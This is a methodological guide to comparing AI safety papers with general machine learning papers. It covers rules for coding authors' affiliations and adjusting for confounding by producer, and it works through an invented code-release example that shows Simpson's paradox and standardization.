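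AI labs that evaluate their own models have a similar conflict of interest, though we can't tell from the medical figures how strongly it affects them. A rubric for AI papers should include an item on whether the conclusion goes beyond the results. Coders should also record whether the conclusion favours the organisation that produced the paper, so the team can look for the pattern Cochrane found.

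### Coding the producer

Many papers have authors from both companies and universities, so separating papers by producer requires a rule for deciding who produced each one. Google DeepMind led 42 of the safety papers in the conference tracker but appeared on 107. The other 65 are lab research under a rule that counts any company author, but a rule based on who led the work would attribute them to whoever led them.

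Suppose that a paper has four university authors, one of whom led the work, and one company author. Existing studies would code it in three different ways:

| Source | Rule | Code for this paper |
|---|---|---|
| Coakley and colleagues | Any industry author makes it an industry paper | Industry |
| Aitken and colleagues | Any industry author takes precedence, then any non-profit author | Industry |
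| Strauss and colleagues | Each institution gets a share in proportion to its authors | 80% university, 20% company |
| Conference tracker | The organisation that led the work | University |

Aitken and colleagues reason that one company author probably gives the whole team access to the company's resources. When they instead classified each paper by where most of its authors worked, their main results changed little. Coakley and colleagues chose their rule because only 11 of the 400 papers they used to develop their method had exclusively industry authors, too few to test whether the software could recognise such papers.

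A comparison also needs a rule for authors with two affiliations. Strauss and colleagues assigned each author one affiliation, giving preference to the 11 institutions in their study. An author who listed a university outside the study first and Google second would count as a Google author.

Fellowship programmes make it even harder to categorise papers by who produced them. MATS, which pairs newcomers to safety research with experienced mentors, led 48 papers in the tracker, more than any other organisation. The tracker credits such programmes even when they appear only in the acknowledgements. A MATS paper might have a doctoral student as first author and a mentor from a company lab, so coders could reasonably call it academic, independent or lab work. Mila, an academic AI institute in Montreal, came second with 46 papers, partly because the tracker's software assigned papers to it more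 readily than to companies.

#### What author lists leave out

Authors' affiliations also don't show funding or past employment. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) examined 295 articles in leading journals. Only 8% had an author employed in the industry, and 20% revealed an industry tie anywhere in the text. Using public records, the team found that 49% had authors who had recently been funded by, collaborated with or worked for a social media company. The true share may be higher, because the records contained only 14% of the years of company funding that the team could identify for the journals' academic editors.

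Author lists can also obscure who did the work. In *Sponsors' participation in conduct and reporting of industry trials* (2012), Lundh, Krogsbøll and Gøtzsche studied 69 industry-sponsored trials published in *The Lancet*. Only one trial had its data entered by academic authors without help from the sponsor or its contractor.

Some studies classify papers by funder rather than affiliation, as *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) does. Affiliation is probably the better guide to computing power and disclosure rules, while funding may be the better guide to incentives. A team should record both and decide in advance which to use for its main result.

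#### A rule for mixed author lists

Coders could apply these steps:

1. Copy every author's affiliations from the paper, along with any funders, fellowships and free access to models or computing power in the acknowledgements.
2. Give each author one affiliation. Use the place where they did the work if the paper states it, as it may for an intern, and otherwise the first one listed.
3. Count a fellow as part of the organisation that runs the fellowship. A company's fellow goes with the labs and a non-profit's fellow with the independents.
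4. Give the paper to the first author's group. If first authors from different groups share the credit equally, use the last author's group.
5. Mark the paper as mixed if its authors come from more than one group.

Classifying papers by the first author's affiliation is sensible in AI research, where that person has usually done most of the work. But one company co-author may be enough to stop a team from releasing its code, so the analysts should repeat the comparison, counting every paper with a company author as lab work. They can also treat mixed papers as a fourth group if there are enough of them.

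### Comparing like with like

Producer is a confounder when it differs between the fields and also affects the score. This invented example shows how much difference that can make to the share of papers that release their code:

| Producer | Share of safety papers | Safety papers with code | Share of machine learning papers | Machine learning papers with code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company labs | 60% | 30% | 20% | 25% |
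| Universities | 20% | 75% | 75% | 70% |
| Independents | 20% | 60% | 5% | 55% |

The overall rates are

safety: 0.60 × 30 + 0.20 × 75 + 0.20 × 60 = 45%

machine learning: 0.20 × 25 + 0.75 × 70 + 0.05 × 55 = 60%

Safety papers release code less often overall, but 5 percentage points more often within every group. This reversal is called Simpson's paradox. It happens here because labs write most of the safety papers and rarely release code in either field. The difference in who writes the papers lowers safety's overall rate by about 20 points, and its lead within each group offsets only 5 of those points, leaving safety about 15 points behind.

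Standardization means recomputing both averages as if the fields had the same mix of producers. With equal weights for the three groups, safety leads by 55% to 50%:

safety: (30 + 75 + 60) / 3 = 55%

machine learning: (25 + 70 + 55) / 3 = 50%

Because safety leads by 5 points in every group, any other set of weights would give the same lead. In real data, the gap usually varies between groups, so the weights affect the result. Suppose safety led by 15 points among labs, trailed by 5 among universities and tied among independents. Safety would lead by 8 points if the groups were weighted by its own mix of producers, and trail by about 1 if they were weighted by machine learning's mix. The team should choose the weights before it sees the scores, and publish the results for each group so that readers can apply their own weights.

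#### When to adjust

The right figure depends on which of the three questions about rigor someone is asking. A reader who wants to know what to expect from a typical safety paper needs the raw figure. Fewer than half of the safety papers in the example come with code, and adjusting for who produced them doesn't change how often a reader will find it missing.

Testing the claim that safety's norms discourage openness requires a figure adjusted for who produced the work. In the example, labs, universities and independent researchers all release code slightly more often when they work on safety, so the raw gap is not evidence for the claim. Adjusting for the producer still doesn't prove that the field causes the remaining difference. Safety papers may be newer, for instance, or cover topics where code is easier to share.

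#### Groups with few or no papers

If one field has no papers from a particular type of producer, the team can't compare the fields for that group. It should drop the group from both fields and say that the result covers only the remaining groups. If it guessed the missing value instead, the adjusted figure would depend on that guess.

Comparisons between very small groups are nearly as unreliable. Only six of the papers that Aitken and colleagues sampled were from non-profits. Five of them shared code, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 44% to 97%. *Relationship between Research Outcomes and Risk of Bias, Study Sponsorship* examined reviews of artificially sweetened drinks and weight, only four of which were sponsored by the sweetener industry. Three of those four had favourable results, compared with one of the 23 without industry sponsorship. Favourable results were therefore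 about 17 times as common in the industry-sponsored reviews, but the confidence interval for that ratio runs from 2.3 to 127.

Merging a small group with a larger one can bring back the original problem. If the team in the example combined universities and independents, 67.5% of safety papers and 69.1% of machine learning papers in the merged group would have code. Safety would trail by 1.6 points, although it leads in each group separately. Drawing extra papers from the small group would be better, provided the team weights them correctly.

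#### When producer and venue go together

AI labs often publish research on their own blogs, which aren't open to universities. Strauss and colleagues counted research posts from Anthropic's and OpenAI's websites as papers, but took the universities' work from a database of publications. Anyone who compared the rigor of those two sets would be comparing venues as well as producers.

If labs publish their safety work on blogs and their machine learning work at conferences, comparing labs only with labs still mixes the effect of the field with that of the venue. The team should count each field's papers for every combination of producer and venue before scoring. Where both fields have enough papers in a combination, such as lab papers at one conference, the team can compare them directly. Where only one field has papers, no statistical adjustment can separate the two effects.

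#### Adjusting away the field's own effect

Adjustment can also remove part of what the team wants to measure. Suppose many safety questions require access to unreleased models. A university researcher who takes up safety may then have to join a lab and follow its disclosure rules. If those rules stop the researcher from sharing code, the choice of field led to that change. The adjusted lead of 5 points leaves out this effect, so the raw gap of 15 points may be closer to the field's full influence.

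The raw gap would be misleading if companies had instead taken up safety research for their own reasons, such as protecting their products. Both explanations could be partly true, and a sample of papers can't show how much each matters. The team could learn more by comparing the papers people wrote before and after switching fields, though people who switch may not be typical.

The same caution applies to other adjustments. If posting work without peer review is a norm in safety research, adjusting for peer review would hide the effect of that norm.

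### A model results table

The table at the end of this section applies the example to 400 papers from each field, with margins of error at 95% confidence. With equal weights, safety's lead could be anywhere from about −5 to 15 points, so chance could easily produce a reversal. More than half of the variance comes from 20 papers by independent machine learning researchers. Weighting the groups by the combined mix of both samples (40% labs, 47.5% universities and 12.5% independents) gives those papers less influence and reduces the margin from 10 points to 7. Reducing it further, to 5, would take about 900 papers per field.

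The last row tests the rule for coding papers as university or lab work. Suppose that 30 of the university-led safety papers and 60 of the university-led machine learning papers have a company co-author, and that 60% of each set release code. If the team counts all 90 as lab papers, the lab rates become 33% for safety and 40% for machine learning, so safety no longer leads in every group. Its lead with equal weights shrinks from 5 points to 3.

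| Papers that release code | AI safety | Machine learning | Safety lead in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| All papers, unadjusted | 180 of 400 (45%) | 241 of 400 (60%) | −15 ± 7 |
| Led by company labs | 72 of 240 (30%) | 20 of 80 (25%) | 5 ± 11 |
| Led by universities | 60 of 80 (75%) | 210 of 300 (70%) | 5 ± 11 |
| Led by independents | 48 of 80 (60%) | 11 of 20 (55%) | 5 ± 24 |
| Adjusted, equal weights | 55% | 50% | 5 ± 10 |
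| Adjusted, combined mix | 55% | 50% | 5 ± 7 |
| Adjusted, equal weights, any company author counts as a lab | 59% | 56% | 3 ± 10 |
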